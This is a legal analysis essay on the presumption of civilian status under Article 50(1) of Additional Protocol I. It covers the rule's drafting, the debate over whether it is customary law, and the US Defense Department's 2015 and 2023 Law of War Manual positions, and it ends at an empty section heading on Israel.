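# The presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt: Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I and its standing in customary law

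## What does Article 50(1) require when a person's status is in doubt?

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, defines who counts as a civilian. Its second sentence, the doubt rule, sets out how an attacker must treat a person who may or may not be one: "In case of doubt whether a person is a civilian ..."

More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States and Israel have not, so the doubt rule binds them only if it is also part of customary law. Customary law is unwritten and binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The doubt rule's customary status is disputed, and the US Department of Defense has taken both sides in successive versions of its Law of War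 Manual (the DoD Manual). But the rule is hard to apply even for states that have joined the treaty, because lawyers disagree about when doubt begins and which kinds of doubt count.

### Civilians and the loss of protection

The doubt rule serves the principle of distinction, which requires each side to direct its operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51(2) therefore forbids attacks on civilians. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, and in return the enemy may attack them at any time, even when they are not fighting, until they surrender or wounds put them out of action. Civilians have no right to kill enemy soldiers and are not open to attack in the same way.

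Article 50(1) defines civilians as everyone except members of a party's armed forces, including militias and resistance movements that fight for it, and participants in a *levée en masse*, inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. Civilians are defined in much the same way in civil wars, but the people excluded are members of the state's forces and members of organized armed groups, the non-state forces on the other side.

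A civilian can lose protection without ceasing to be a civilian. Under Article 51(3) the immunity holds "unless and for such time as" the person takes a direct part in hostilities. The treaty does not define that phrase. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and interprets this body of law, tried to do so in 2009. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* sets three conditions, and an act must meet all of them:

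- The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The purpose of the act must be to help one side against the other, so a violent robbery under cover of the fighting does not qualify.

Loading bombs onto an aircraft for a strike counts as direct participation in hostilities, even if the aircraft leaves the next day, but moving the same bombs from a factory to a depot for unspecified later use does not. Civilians who participate directly lose their protection from attack during the act and the journeys to and from it, then regain it. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". The ICRC defends it, arguing that a civilian who fought last week may not fight again and poses no military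 threat in the meantime.

Members of organized armed groups do not regain civilian protection between operations, since that would let them fight at night and farm in safety by day. The ICRC counts as members only people with a "continuous combat function", meaning those whose lasting role is to prepare, carry out or command combat operations. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, side with the states and commentators who treat any member as a lawful target. The choice between these views changes what an attacker can be in doubt about. Suppose a man keeps an insurgent group's accounts. On the broader view, the attacker needs to establish only that he belongs to the group. On the ICRC's view he is a civilian, and an attacker who knows that he belongs to the group must still find out what he does there.

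### "Presumed" and "considered"

The ICRC's draft of the treaty used the word "presumed". At the 1974–1977 diplomatic conference in Geneva, some delegations wanted to keep it so that unscrupulous belligerents could not deny civilians their protection. Others wanted wording that a soldier would find easier to understand. Delegates also saw a possible conflict with the law on prisoners of war. Under Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, captured fighters whose status is in doubt keep that Convention's protection until a tribunal decides their status. Article 45(1) of the Protocol went further, providing that a captured person who took part in hostilities and claims prisoner-of-war status "shall be presumed" to have it. The same person could then be presumed a civilian before capture and a prisoner of war after it. The working group replaced "presumed" with "considered" and noted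 that the two rules apply in different circumstances.

The conference also rejected two proposals to specify when the presumption would end. Australia wanted it to last until the person's status "is otherwise established", and Belgium and the United Kingdom until there were "reasonable grounds for supposing that he is about to commit a hostile act". The second proposal would have set a standard of evidence and tied it to what the person was doing. Without it, as Schmitt and Schauss observe, the conference left the meaning of "doubt" unsettled. The same committee adopted the presumption in identical words for the companion treaty on civil wars, but the final text of that treaty has no rule on doubt.

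Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, two law professors at the US Military Academy, argue in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on the academy's law-of-war blog Articles of War, that the change from "presumed" to "considered" matters a good deal. They start from a standard canon of interpretation, that different words in one treaty should carry different meanings. The prisoner-of-war presumption is a starting assumption that stands until a tribunal rules, and it brings burdens and standards of proof with it. That may suit a detention camp, but not a patrol under fire, most of whose members have never handled a legal presumption. They therefore argue that "considered" must impose a more modest rule, under which a soldier who actually doubts a person's status must act as though the person is a civilian, but does not begin from a default that he has to rebut. On this reading, "presumption" is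 the wrong name for the rule.

Schmitt and Schauss still call the rule a presumption. They say the delegates changed "presumed" to "considered" only to remove the clash with the prisoner-of-war rule. They cite the commentary by Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who all took part in the conference and wrote that the change was not substantive and that "considered" here means "presumed". The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol also supports this reading, since it would have attackers treat people of doubtful status as civilians "until further information is available", which is how a rebuttable presumption works.

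Schmitt and Schauss have the better case on the drafting history. Nasu and Watts also cite the Bothe commentary, for the point that attackers must act honestly on the information they have and not on speculation, but a footnote on the same page treats "considered" and "presumed" as equivalent. They also say the final text was meant to stop unscrupulous belligerents, but at the conference that was the argument for keeping "presumed". Their practical point still stands, because the ICRC largely accepts that the standard of doubt in targeting is not the strict one used in criminal trials and depends on how certain an attacker can reasonably be in the circumstances.

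The parallel rule on objects makes it even harder to read much into the word "considered". Article 52(3) covers things "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. If it is doubtful whether one of them is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. The conference kept "presumed" in this article, though the rule is otherwise narrower than Article 50(1). As Nasu and Watts point out, it leaves out things without a purely civilian purpose, such as means of transport and communications facilities, and it concerns only present use, so it does not protect a building that has become a military objective because of its location. (Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can bar attacks on other objects as well.) Delegates also contested it more on practical grounds. Some sought an exception for the front line, where defenders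 routinely fight from civilian buildings, but failed to get it. The US delegation objected that a soldier risking his life could not be expected to give the benefit of the doubt to objects, "as distinguished from people". If "considered" were the weaker word, the treaty would protect a house more firmly than the people inside it, and nothing in the drafting suggests that anyone wanted that.

### Verification, and the point at which doubt begins

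An attacker must try to verify the target before turning to the doubt rule. Under the verification duty in Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. According to the ICRC, the attacker first tries to establish whether the person is a civilian and, if so, whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities. If doubt remains, the attacker must treat him as protected. The attacker must keep checking once the attack is under way and call it off if the target turns out to be protected.

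Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a man with a weapon who is walking towards an insurgent base camp. He may belong to the group, or he may carry the weapon because the area is lawless. Suppose a drone overhead could follow him for another hour at no cost to the mission. The verification duty then calls for the hour, and what he does on reaching the camp may settle the matter. Suppose instead that the drone has to leave and the question is still open. The attacker has now done everything feasible, and if the verification duty were the only rule he could argue that he was free to fire. The doubt rule closes off that argument. (How much doubt has to remain before it does so is a separate problem. Schmitt and Schauss are clear that some lawful attacks go ahead in spite of some doubt.)

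When the rule applies is also disputed. Nasu and Watts hold that it applies only when there are "mixed indications", some pointing to a fighter and some to a civilian. In their view, it does not apply to an attacker who has no reason to question that the target is military, and they cite a passage in the Danish military manual on cases where the presumption does not apply. The opposing view makes civilian status the starting point of every decision. The DoD Manual has taken this view since 2023, and Nasu and Watts object that it goes further than the treaty. The ICRC reasons similarly about civilians who may be taking part in hostilities, treating protection as the general rule until the conditions for an exception are met.

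The two views agree more often than the argument between them suggests. Under both, an attacker who knows nothing about a person may not attack, since even the narrow reading does not permit firing on speculation, and an attacker may fire on a uniformed column advancing with tanks. The views differ when the attacker has one sign that the person is a fighter and no sign of anything else. On the mixed-indications view, there is arguably nothing to weigh against the sign, so no doubt arises and the rule does not apply. On the starting-point view, the sign must be strong enough to displace the assumption that the person is a civilian. The words "in case of doubt" give Nasu and Watts some support because they make the rule conditional. But an attacker can be in doubt simply because he knows very little, and the text does not require conflicting evidence.

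### Doubt about status and doubt about conduct

Doubt about status is doubt about whether a person belongs to the enemy's forces. Attackers are also often unsure what a person is doing. Schmitt and Schauss describe a person digging a hole beside a road. The attacker may be quite certain that the digger is a civilian but not know whether he is clearing a ditch or burying a bomb. If he is burying a bomb, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and the attacker may kill him while he does it.

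Article 50(1) does not obviously cover doubt about whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. It applies to doubt "whether a person is a civilian", and a civilian who plants a bomb is still a civilian. The ICRC nevertheless applies the same presumption to conduct. It argues that civilian protection is the rule and direct participation the exception, so an attacker who cannot tell whether the exception applies must follow the rule. It adds that the experts it consulted agreed. This is a weaker basis than the ICRC has for doubt about status in wars between states, where it can cite Article 50(1) itself.

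Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan report in *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), also on Articles of War, that the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, split on the question. Some thought that the presumption covers some forms of doubt but not necessarily doubt about conduct.

Michael Schmitt, writing separately about the ICRC's guidance, would reverse the presumption. As Radončić and Stanley-Ryan summarise his argument, a civilian who chooses to behave in a way that creates the doubt has exposed himself to it and should not benefit from it. On this view, an attacker who cannot tell whether the conduct amounts to direct participation may presume that it does and attack. A narrow presumption also, in theory, protects civilians by giving them a reason to keep well away from the fighting. Yoram Dinstein, another scholar of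 the law of war, makes a similar but weaker claim when he writes that soldiers "can hardly be blamed" for firing back at someone who carries arms in a conflict zone and whose actions they misread. This excuses a mistake made in the face of an apparent threat, but does not allow an attacker to presume direct participation whenever there is doubt.

Nils Melzer, who wrote the ICRC's guidance, replied that the doubt often has little to do with the civilian's choices. Soldiers become unsure about people because of where those people are. His example is a person approaching a checkpoint, which someone who lives on the far side has to do. The reply seriously weakens Schmitt's case for shifting the risk, which depends on a voluntary choice, because an attacker who is unsure what a person is doing will seldom know whether the person had one. It is less effective where a civilian picks up a rifle and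 walks towards the shooting.

The ICRC's position is also less demanding at close quarters than it first appears. Soldiers may still use force against a civilian who poses a grave threat without clearly taking part in hostilities, provided they keep to the standards of self-defence and law enforcement. A guard facing a car that will not stop may therefore have grounds to shoot, whichever presumption is correct. An aircrew watching a man dig beside an empty road faces no such threat. If they cannot find out what he is burying, they could fire under Schmitt's presumption but not under the ICRC's.

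## Does the doubt rule bind states that have not joined the treaty?

Additional Protocol I has 175 parties according to Switzerland, which keeps the official record, and about twenty states remain outside it. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs lists 174 parties in *Protocole additionnel aux Conventions de Genève du 12 août 1949*, and its *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2025) adds Andorra, which joined on 19 June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified. Israel, India, Indonesia and Turkey are not on the list. Commentators give different totals. In one series of blog posts in 2023, Nasu and Watts counted 177 parties, while Michael Schmitt counted 174 in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023).

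States that have not joined the Protocol can be bound only by a doubt rule in customary law, which may differ from Article 50(1). Fausto Pocar's *To What Extent Is Protocol I Customary International Law?* relies on the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling in Nicaragua v. United States that a treaty rule and a customary rule can have the same content and still exist separately. It adds that lawyers may interpret and apply the two under different principles. The United States has not joined the Protocol and Germany has, so an American pilot could be bound by a looser doubt rule than a German pilot flying the same mission.

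### The ICRC study

The ICRC study of 2005 is the most ambitious attempt to write down the customary law of war. When the ICRC offered to take on the work in the 1990s, it had in mind cases where a treaty has no rule on a problem, or has one that does not apply because the state concerned is not a party. The first volume sets out 161 rules with a commentary on each, and the second collects the practice behind them.

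None of the ICRC's numbered rules contains the doubt rule for persons. Rule 5, as the Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes it, defines civilians as "persons who are not members of the armed forces" and the civilian population as all persons who are civilians. These definitions correspond to the first sentence of Article 50(1) and the text of Article 50(2). The doubt rule comes between them in the treaty, but the ICRC left it out. Rule 6 restates civilian immunity and its exception for direct participation, and doesn't mention doubt either.

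In its commentary to Rule 6, the ICRC calls the question complex and notes that some states have copied the treaty rule into their military manuals, while others have worried about the military consequences of reading it strictly. For wars between states, it concludes that an attacker in doubt must make "a careful assessment" of whether there are enough indications to warrant an attack, and that looking suspicious does not automatically make someone a target.

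The commentary's rule is weaker than the treaty's, under which a person must be treated as a civilian if the attacker is in doubt. Under the commentary, the attacker should consider the evidence carefully and decide on that basis, but there is no default for close cases. How much the two rules differ in practice depends on how much doubt triggers the treaty rule, and some parties to the treaty set that threshold high.

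*Customary International Humanitarian Law, Volume II*, edited by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, gives 33 entries of practice on doubt about a person's character, compared with 82 on the basic principle of distinction. The entries on distinction, which indicate what the ICRC counted as practice, include treaties, the military manuals of about twenty states, criminal statutes, orders to troops, pleadings before the International Court of Justice and resolutions of the UN General Assembly. The editors found no national case law. Nearly all of this material records what governments wrote or said, and very little of it records what their forces did when they were unsure whether someone was a civilian.

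### Manuals and judgments

Still, Radončić and Stanley-Ryan report that most of the state practice the ICRC identified recognises the presumption, and that even the softest wording gives a person "the benefit of the doubt".

Supporters most often cite the 2004 appeal judgment in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander convicted by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Pocar presided over the appeal. The Appeals Chamber had to decide what "civilian population" meant in the definition of crimes against humanity under customary law when the crimes took place. It held that the provisions of Article 50 "may largely be viewed as reflecting customary law". It then quoted the doubt rule, but said that the rule concerns the conduct expected of a soldier and that at a soldier's criminal trial the prosecution has to prove that the victim was a civilian.

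The judgment supports a customary rule, but with very little reasoning. The word "largely" leaves room for exceptions, which the judges did not identify. They did not examine state practice on doubt, and the authority they cited for the state of customary law was a report by the UN Secretary-General about the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which contain no doubt rule for targeting. They also did not need the rule to decide the appeal. The prosecution had argued that people of uncertain status must be presumed civilians, and the Chamber answered that the prosecution had to prove their status. However, the judges were setting out customary law, and they described the rule as an "imperative" for soldiers without suggesting that it bound only those whose governments had ratified the Protocol.

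Later rulings add little. The Case Matrix Network, which compiles international criminal case law, reproduces passages from two ICTY trial judgments, *Strugar* (2005) and *Karadžić* (2016). Both restate the doubt rule from Article 50(1) without discussing whether it is also custom. The tribunal often had no reason to decide that question. Pocar points out that the judges at Blaškić's original trial noted that Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina had both ratified the Protocol and were bound by it whatever its customary status. Pocar also warns against treating any such ruling as a precedent. International law has no hierarchy of courts, so a judgment is only evidence of what the customary rule is, though later debates have often treated a court's opinion as decisive.

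Schmitt takes it as given that Article 50(1) is customary law and cites the Blaškić appeal for this. He rejects the reading that any doubt at all rules out an attack, which he considers unrealistic and says the drafters never intended. His position is easier to defend than the claim that all of Article 50(1), read strictly, is customary law, because it can accommodate states that accept the rule but qualify it. It also means that the rule binds non-parties but restricts them less than it might seem to.

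### Obeying the treaty or following custom

Nasu and Watts consider the question "unsettled". They say that academic writers who call the rule customary have not shown this with any empirical rigour, and they doubt that anyone easily could. States rarely disclose how they choose targets, even to allies, and they disclose their legal reasoning even less often. Evidence is especially scarce for a rule about doubt, because a commander who obeys it usually does not attack, which leaves outsiders little to study.

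Even with full access to the files, a researcher would struggle to tell whether a state was following a customary rule or only the treaty. If a German crew holds fire because it cannot tell whether a man is a fighter, it may be doing so because Germany is a party to the Protocol. Its restraint therefore does not show that Germany believes a customary rule exists as well. The same is true of 174 other states. The American jurist Richard Baxter observed in 1970 that the more states join a treaty, the harder it becomes to prove what the law is outside it, because fewer states are left whose conduct can be evidence of that law. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox.

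Pocar would still count the conduct of parties as evidence of custom. He argues that the treaty is itself an important piece of state practice, though it must be assessed carefully. He also cites the jurist Theodor Meron's suggestion that there is evidence of *opinio juris* if a party shows that it regards an act as required by general law as well as by the treaty.

Such evidence is easy to find for the principle of distinction. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck quote a Swedish manual that describes the principle in the Protocol as part of customary law. They also quote a 1992 report to Congress in which the US Department of Defense called the relevant article a codification of customary practice, "and therefore binding on all". The department said nothing like that about the doubt rule until 2023, and in 2015 it denied that custom contained such a rule.

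A more basic objection, which Nasu and Watts attribute to Marco Sassòli, a Swiss scholar of humanitarian law, is that customary law may not be refined enough to contain presumptions. Custom grows out of what states do, while a presumption is a step in someone's reasoning. Two armies could spare the same people, one because it presumes that everyone is a civilian and the other because it wants good evidence before it fires, and an observer could not tell them apart. This is a good argument against finding a formal presumption in custom, with burdens and standards of proof. It is a much weaker argument against a customary prohibition on attacking people without adequate grounds, because that prohibition concerns conduct.

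Pocar offers a test that could show, without a survey of practice, that part of the doubt rule binds states outside the treaty. When a treaty adds something new to a customary principle, the addition does not bind those states until it becomes generally accepted. But if the treaty only spells out what the principle already implies, they are bound from the start, because otherwise they could use the treaty's text to narrow a duty they already had. Pocar does not apply the test to the doubt rule, and it would support only part of that rule. The Blaškić judges held that custom absolutely prohibits targeting civilians. That prohibition would be almost worthless if attackers could fire at anyone they did not positively know to be a civilian, so it must imply some rule against firing at people whose status is unknown. It does not imply any particular level of certainty, or a presumption that lasts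 until someone rebuts it, so supporters of those elements still need evidence of practice.

### The object rule as a test

The parallel rule on civilian objects offers one way around the Baxter paradox, because the United States accepted it in a different treaty. The Amended Mines Protocol of 1996 restricts the use of mines and booby-traps, and its Article 3(8)(a) repeats the doubt rule for objects in identical words. The United States joined in 1999. According to Schmitt, the letter that submitted the treaty to the Senate in 1997 described the obligation as "already a feature of customary international law applicable to all weapons". The United States was not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it cannot have taken this position to comply with Article 52(3), that treaty's rule on objects.

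One could argue that the rule for persons must be customary too. The American delegation at Geneva implied that people had a stronger claim than objects to the benefit of the doubt, and a state that presumes a school to be civilian in cases of doubt would have trouble explaining why it does not do the same for a person.

But that is an argument from consistency. A customary rule requires practice and *opinio juris* on that rule, and the letter was about objects. The sentence on doubt also belongs to a longer paragraph that prohibits placing mines indiscriminately, and the officials who called the obligation customary may have been thinking mainly of the prohibition. Soldiers usually have some time to decide where to lay a mine, so a government gives up less by accepting a presumption there than it would for a rifleman who has seconds to decide whether to shoot. Despite the letter, the Department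 of Defense denied in 2015 that custom contained a presumption for either persons or objects. The letter makes a customary rule for persons more plausible without proving it, and it makes a government that accepts one rule and rejects the other look inconsistent.

Other experts have avoided the word "presumption". Nasu and Watts point to a manual on air and missile warfare, written by specialists at a Harvard programme, which allows an attack on an object whose status is in doubt only if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that it is a military objective. They suspect the drafters knew that important states outside the treaty objected to a presumption. However, the passage they quote covers only objects, and Schmitt cites the same manual on how much doubt triggers a civilian presumption.

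### Civil wars

No treaty rule on doubt covers civil wars, so any such rule must come from custom, whether or not a state has joined Protocol I. In principle, this should make the evidence of custom easier to interpret, because a government that spares a person of doubtful status in a civil war cannot be doing so because Article 50(1) requires it.

There is very little evidence. In its commentary to Rule 6, the ICRC acknowledged that states had hardly addressed doubt in civil wars. It thought a clear rule desirable and concluded that the same careful assessment "seems justified" in those wars. That is cautious wording for a study of existing law, and it reads more like a recommendation than a finding.

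The lack of treaty text does not rule out a doubt rule in civil wars, however. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck record that the drafters of the companion treaty on civil wars also dropped the principle of distinction in its general form. The article won 36 votes to 19 in the final session, with 36 abstentions, just short of the two-thirds it needed. Nobody now argues that the parties to a civil war may ignore the difference between fighters and civilians, and the ICRC applies Rules 5 and 6 to both kinds of conflict. If the core of the doubt rule follows from the ban on attacking civilians, it applies in civil wars too. The stricter version has no comparable basis there. Nasu and Watts recognise that the American change of position in 2023 could matter here, since it came from a state outside the Protocol.

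### Wide acceptance, disputed content

In February 2025, Radončić and Stanley-Ryan wrote that lawyers generally accept the presumption as customary law but disagree on its scope. They count even some of its critics as supporters in a sense, since much of the argument is over which doubts matter and what follows from them. They find agreement that the rule exists to remind combatants not to deliberately target or harm civilians, and that it does not require "absolute conviction" that a target is lawful. They conclude, "Beyond these points little is settled".

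That agreement is limited. The first point adds little to the ban on attacking civilians, and the second concerns only what the rule does not require. A government could accept both and still hold that one ambiguous sign is enough to justify an attack, or that the rule does not cover doubt about what a civilian is doing.

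## What do the United States and Israel hold?

In the first edition of the DoD Manual, issued in June 2015, the US Department of Defense said that the presumption did not bind states outside the Protocol, because "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" under customary international law. It added that no rule stopped commanders from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases. In July 2023, the department removed both statements and told its forces that they have a legal duty to presume civilian status. Israel has not taken as explicit a position either way.

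### The denial of 2015

The department's lawyers argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. They also thought it could reward defenders who hide among civilians. Fighters without uniforms would exploit it, and commanders would have less reason to keep their forces away from the population, which would put more civilians at risk.

The complaint that a presumption also shifts the burden to the attacker comes from W. Hays Parks, a combat veteran and longtime Pentagon lawyer who contributed to drafts of the Manual. Nasu and Watts have "no doubt" that Parks's thinking informed the department's position. Parks accused the Protocol's drafters of refusing to recognise the realities of combat and wrote that the presumption "shifts the burden entirely onto a force engaged in offensive operations". His complaint has some merit, because the defender knows who its fighters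 are and the attacker has to find out. But if the attacker guesses wrong, a civilian dies who probably had no say in where the defender put its fighters.

The department's objections were older than the Manual. Ryan Goodman (2022), in *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, traces them to two declassified reviews of the Protocol by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In 1982 the Chiefs took the doubt rule to forbid a soldier to attack an apparent civilian without "absolute conviction" that the person was a combatant, even if the soldier had reason to believe it. In 1985 they objected that decisions in the fog of war are almost never free of doubt. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes on the blog Articles of War that they also complained that year of extra protection for guerrillas who might find it useful to pass as civilians.

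Goodman, a law professor, replies that the Chiefs rejected a rule that nobody defends. He argues that enough information can overcome the presumption, and that the attacker does not have to eliminate all doubt. He is right about how states have applied the rule, though the words "in case of doubt" suggest the Chiefs' reading.

The 2015 text also kept a ban on attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" about whether a person or object was a military objective, which was hard to reconcile with its denial of a presumption. Goodman quotes Adil Haque, another critic of the Manual, who argues that the ban amounts to a presumption because it forbids attacks on people without evidence that they are lawful targets. Haque's argument works when the attacker knows nothing about a person. It does not establish how much evidence the attacker needs once there is some, and the department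 had left its commanders free to act in doubtful cases where they had some evidence.

### The case for changing it

In November 2016 the department was preparing to amend other parts of the Manual. Hathaway, Lederman and Schmitt (2016), in *Two Lingering Concerns About the Forthcoming Law of War Manual Amendments*, urged it to correct this passage too. They conceded that customary law does not forbid every attack in which some doubt remains, and that it might be difficult to say how much is too much. At a minimum, they wrote, the department should recognise a presumption of civilian status in three situations:

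- The officer has little or no reason to think that the person belongs to enemy forces or is taking a direct part in hostilities.
- Most of the evidence points to civilian status.
- The officer is not "fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target.

Fair confidence is the hardest requirement for an attacker to meet. An officer who thinks a man is slightly more likely to be a fighter than a farmer has some reason to suspect the man, and the balance of evidence supports that suspicion, but few people would call the officer fairly confident. The 2015 text had no equivalent rule for this case.

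The department reissued the Manual in December 2016 with the denial in place. In 2022, Goodman argued that the denial was wrong about both the law and American practice. He found that the two scholarly sources behind it discussed only the presumption for objects. In one of them, an essay, the British lawyer Christopher Greenwood doubted that the object rule was customary, partly because it was missing from the ICRC's original draft of the Protocol, although that draft included the rule for persons. At the Geneva conference, the US delegate had also supported the British proposal on doubt about persons, which the British delegate described as putting "a heavy burden of proof on the soldier". Governments often take positions at conferences that they later abandon, so this support does not prove a customary rule, but it makes it harder to claim that the United States had always found a presumption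 for persons unworkable.

Goodman's evidence of practice is more mixed. A 1976 Air Force pamphlet contained the doubt rule for objects almost word for word. After an American aircraft struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, military investigators wrote that until someone confirmed the site as a lawful target, "it should have been presumed to be a civilian compound". Both examples concern objects. For persons, Goodman relies on a 2019 handbook in which the Army and Marine Corps tell troops to consider a person a civilian in cases of doubt. But the services give "operational and policy reasons" for the instruction, and Brian Cox, a retired Army judge advocate, points out on Articles of War that they describe it in the handbook as "more restrictive" than the law requires. The handbook is therefore good evidence that a presumption is workable, but it does little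 to show that the United States felt legally bound by one.

At a House hearing in March 2022, the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, agreed to review the passage. In February 2023, Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Richard Durbin sent her a list of proposed corrections to the Manual. The department's major concession was the presumption, and by Cox's count it adopted two of their eight substantive suggestions, one of them only in part.

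### What the 2023 text requires

Under the revised section, commanders must treat every person and object as protected from attack until the information they have points to a military objective. If nothing indicates that a person belongs to the enemy's forces, the commander must presume that the person is a civilian. The department calls this the starting point for a commander's judgment.

To overcome the presumption, a commander must assess the available information in good faith and hold "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. There is no fixed standard of proof. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, lists the circumstances that affect what is reasonable: the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the commander is wrong, the risk to friendly forces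 and the military advantage expected from the attack. Speculation is still not enough. The department gives the example of a man of military age, whose age and sex may be relevant but are not enough on their own to make him a target.

A commander must also take feasible precautions to verify the target. The department's examples include checking the location against lists of protected sites, rechecking targets approved some time ago, and using surveillance to identify a target by sight.

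Once commanders have done this, they may attack "even if they have some doubt", if they also respect their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians. A footnote to the presumption adds that it does not subject combat to "complex rules of evidence such as those applied in legal proceedings". Both statements address the Joint Chiefs' old fear of a rule that required absolute conviction. They also leave undefined how certain commanders must be to overcome the presumption.

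Loren Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, concludes that the evidence needed to attack someone seems to be the same under the 2015 and 2023 texts. Commanders still have to identify the person as a military objective, but since 2023 they have had to start by presuming that the person is a protected civilian, where before they started with no presumption. Voss thinks that the new starting point may still affect how commanders handle doubt, and finds that the department added a clearer requirement of reasonableness. That addition probably matters more, because under a test of honesty alone an honest commander's carelessness would not count.

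The department now accepts a presumption of civilian status, but it does not plainly state that Article 50(1) is customary law. It describes its own account of the presumption as "the DoD view of customary international law" and recalls its earlier concerns about readings of the article that would "depart from customary international law". Boothby suspects that it avoided a blunter statement because American commanders had acted in good faith on the previous position. Michael Schmitt, one of the 2016 critics, welcomes the careful wording because it leaves room to reject strict readings of the rule.

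However, Krass (2023) explained in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the Manual reflects the department's views and not necessarily those of the US government as a whole. The drafters consulted lawyers at the State and Justice Departments, so the text is still substantial evidence of American *opinio juris*, but it is not a formal declaration by the United States.

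### Objections and replies

Nasu and Watts, who think the presumption goes further than the treaty, also object that the department made it part of the principle of distinction. They worry that critics will find it easier to accuse American troops of unlawful killing, and that soldiers will hesitate. They ask whether the presumption stops a soldier from aiming at someone or measuring the range, whether a commander can rebut it once for a whole unit, and whether the United States must now regard states that do not apply it as breaking the law. Charles Dunlap (2023), in *DoD's Law of War About-Face Is Problematic for Both Civilians and Warfighters*, calls the change a mistake that could endanger both civilians and warfighters.

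Some of these questions are fairly easy to answer. The text restricts making a person the object of attack, which does not obviously include aiming at someone while deciding whether to fire. Whether a rifleman may rely on a commander's assessment is a more serious question, though under the Manual people may already rely on information from others.

Cox makes a more practical objection on Articles of War: the department never specifies what would overcome the presumption, which a lawyer should be able to explain when telling a commander to presume that a person is a civilian. Geoff Corn, another former Army lawyer, makes the same criticism. Cox reports that every military practitioner he had spoken to disliked the change. He also considers the presumption redundant. He argues that without it, the department's example of a person about whom nothing is known just restates the ordinary definition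 of a civilian.

These complaints are in tension. If the presumption adds nothing to a commander's duties, it should not make lawful attacks harder, and the remaining danger is that soldiers will misunderstand the word "presumption". The missing threshold is a real gap, but the old text had it too. It required good faith and ruled out speculation, but otherwise left the judgment to the commander.

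Cox also appeals to the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, under which an attacker commits the war crime of attacking civilians only if he knows they are civilians. He infers that the duty of distinction does not need a presumption. This confuses what must be proved to convict a soldier with what the law requires of him before he attacks. The judges in the Blaškić appeal distinguished the two, and Cox himself accepts that failing to overcome a presumption might count as a lesser violation.

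Krass responds to the fear that commanders might hesitate by saying that the law still allows them to act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. Michael Meier, then the Army's senior civilian adviser on the law of war, argues on Articles of War that the presumption had always been part of distinction and that the revision describes what American forces already do. In his view, it was never legally defensible to attack with little or no information that the target was military. His argument is convincing for these easy cases, but it does not establish that American forces considered themselves bound by a presumption in hard ones. Cox cites an Army legal handbook that rejected such a presumption from 2016 onwards.

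Schmitt concedes that the word "presumption" could make troops too cautious, and hopes that training and rules of engagement will prevent this. He thinks the question for an attacker is whether the uncertainty is reasonable in the circumstances. Robert Lawless, who teaches law at West Point, takes no side on whether the department should have changed the text. He suggests on Articles of War that the presumption can be strong when an attacker has time to investigate and weak in a firefight. This would explain why the presumption's defenders and critics don't answer each other's arguments, since defenders tend to discuss easy cases and critics hard ones. But Lawless cautions that in a fast enough battle the presumption might become so weak that it would be odd to call it a legal presumption.

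### Since 2023

The 2023 text appears to be still in force in December 2026, as there is no sign that the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has announced a revision or withdrawal. An unannounced change is possible, but the department publicised the 2023 revision in a press release, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, and a reversal would probably attract at least as much attention. The legal system around the Manual may yet change. Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026), a page on a website that screens official statements for loaded language, links to a department news story of 4 November about a forthcoming review of that system.

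The staff and oversight behind targeting decisions have changed. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Hegseth also abolished "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm to civilians during operations. Nick Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior Officers Advised Hegseth to Keep Civilian-Protection Program. He Axed It Anyway*, report that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection programme and that a partial restoration is possible.

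A commander in 2026 has the same legal duty under the Manual to apply the presumption as one in 2023, but the cuts could affect how well commanders carry it out. The department set no fixed standard of proof and relies on good faith, professional judgment and verification, all of which are easier with an independent lawyer and a record of earlier mistakes. Rose and Allam report that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, but that total does not separate people an attacker mistook for fighters from people who died in attacks on someone else.

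### Israel

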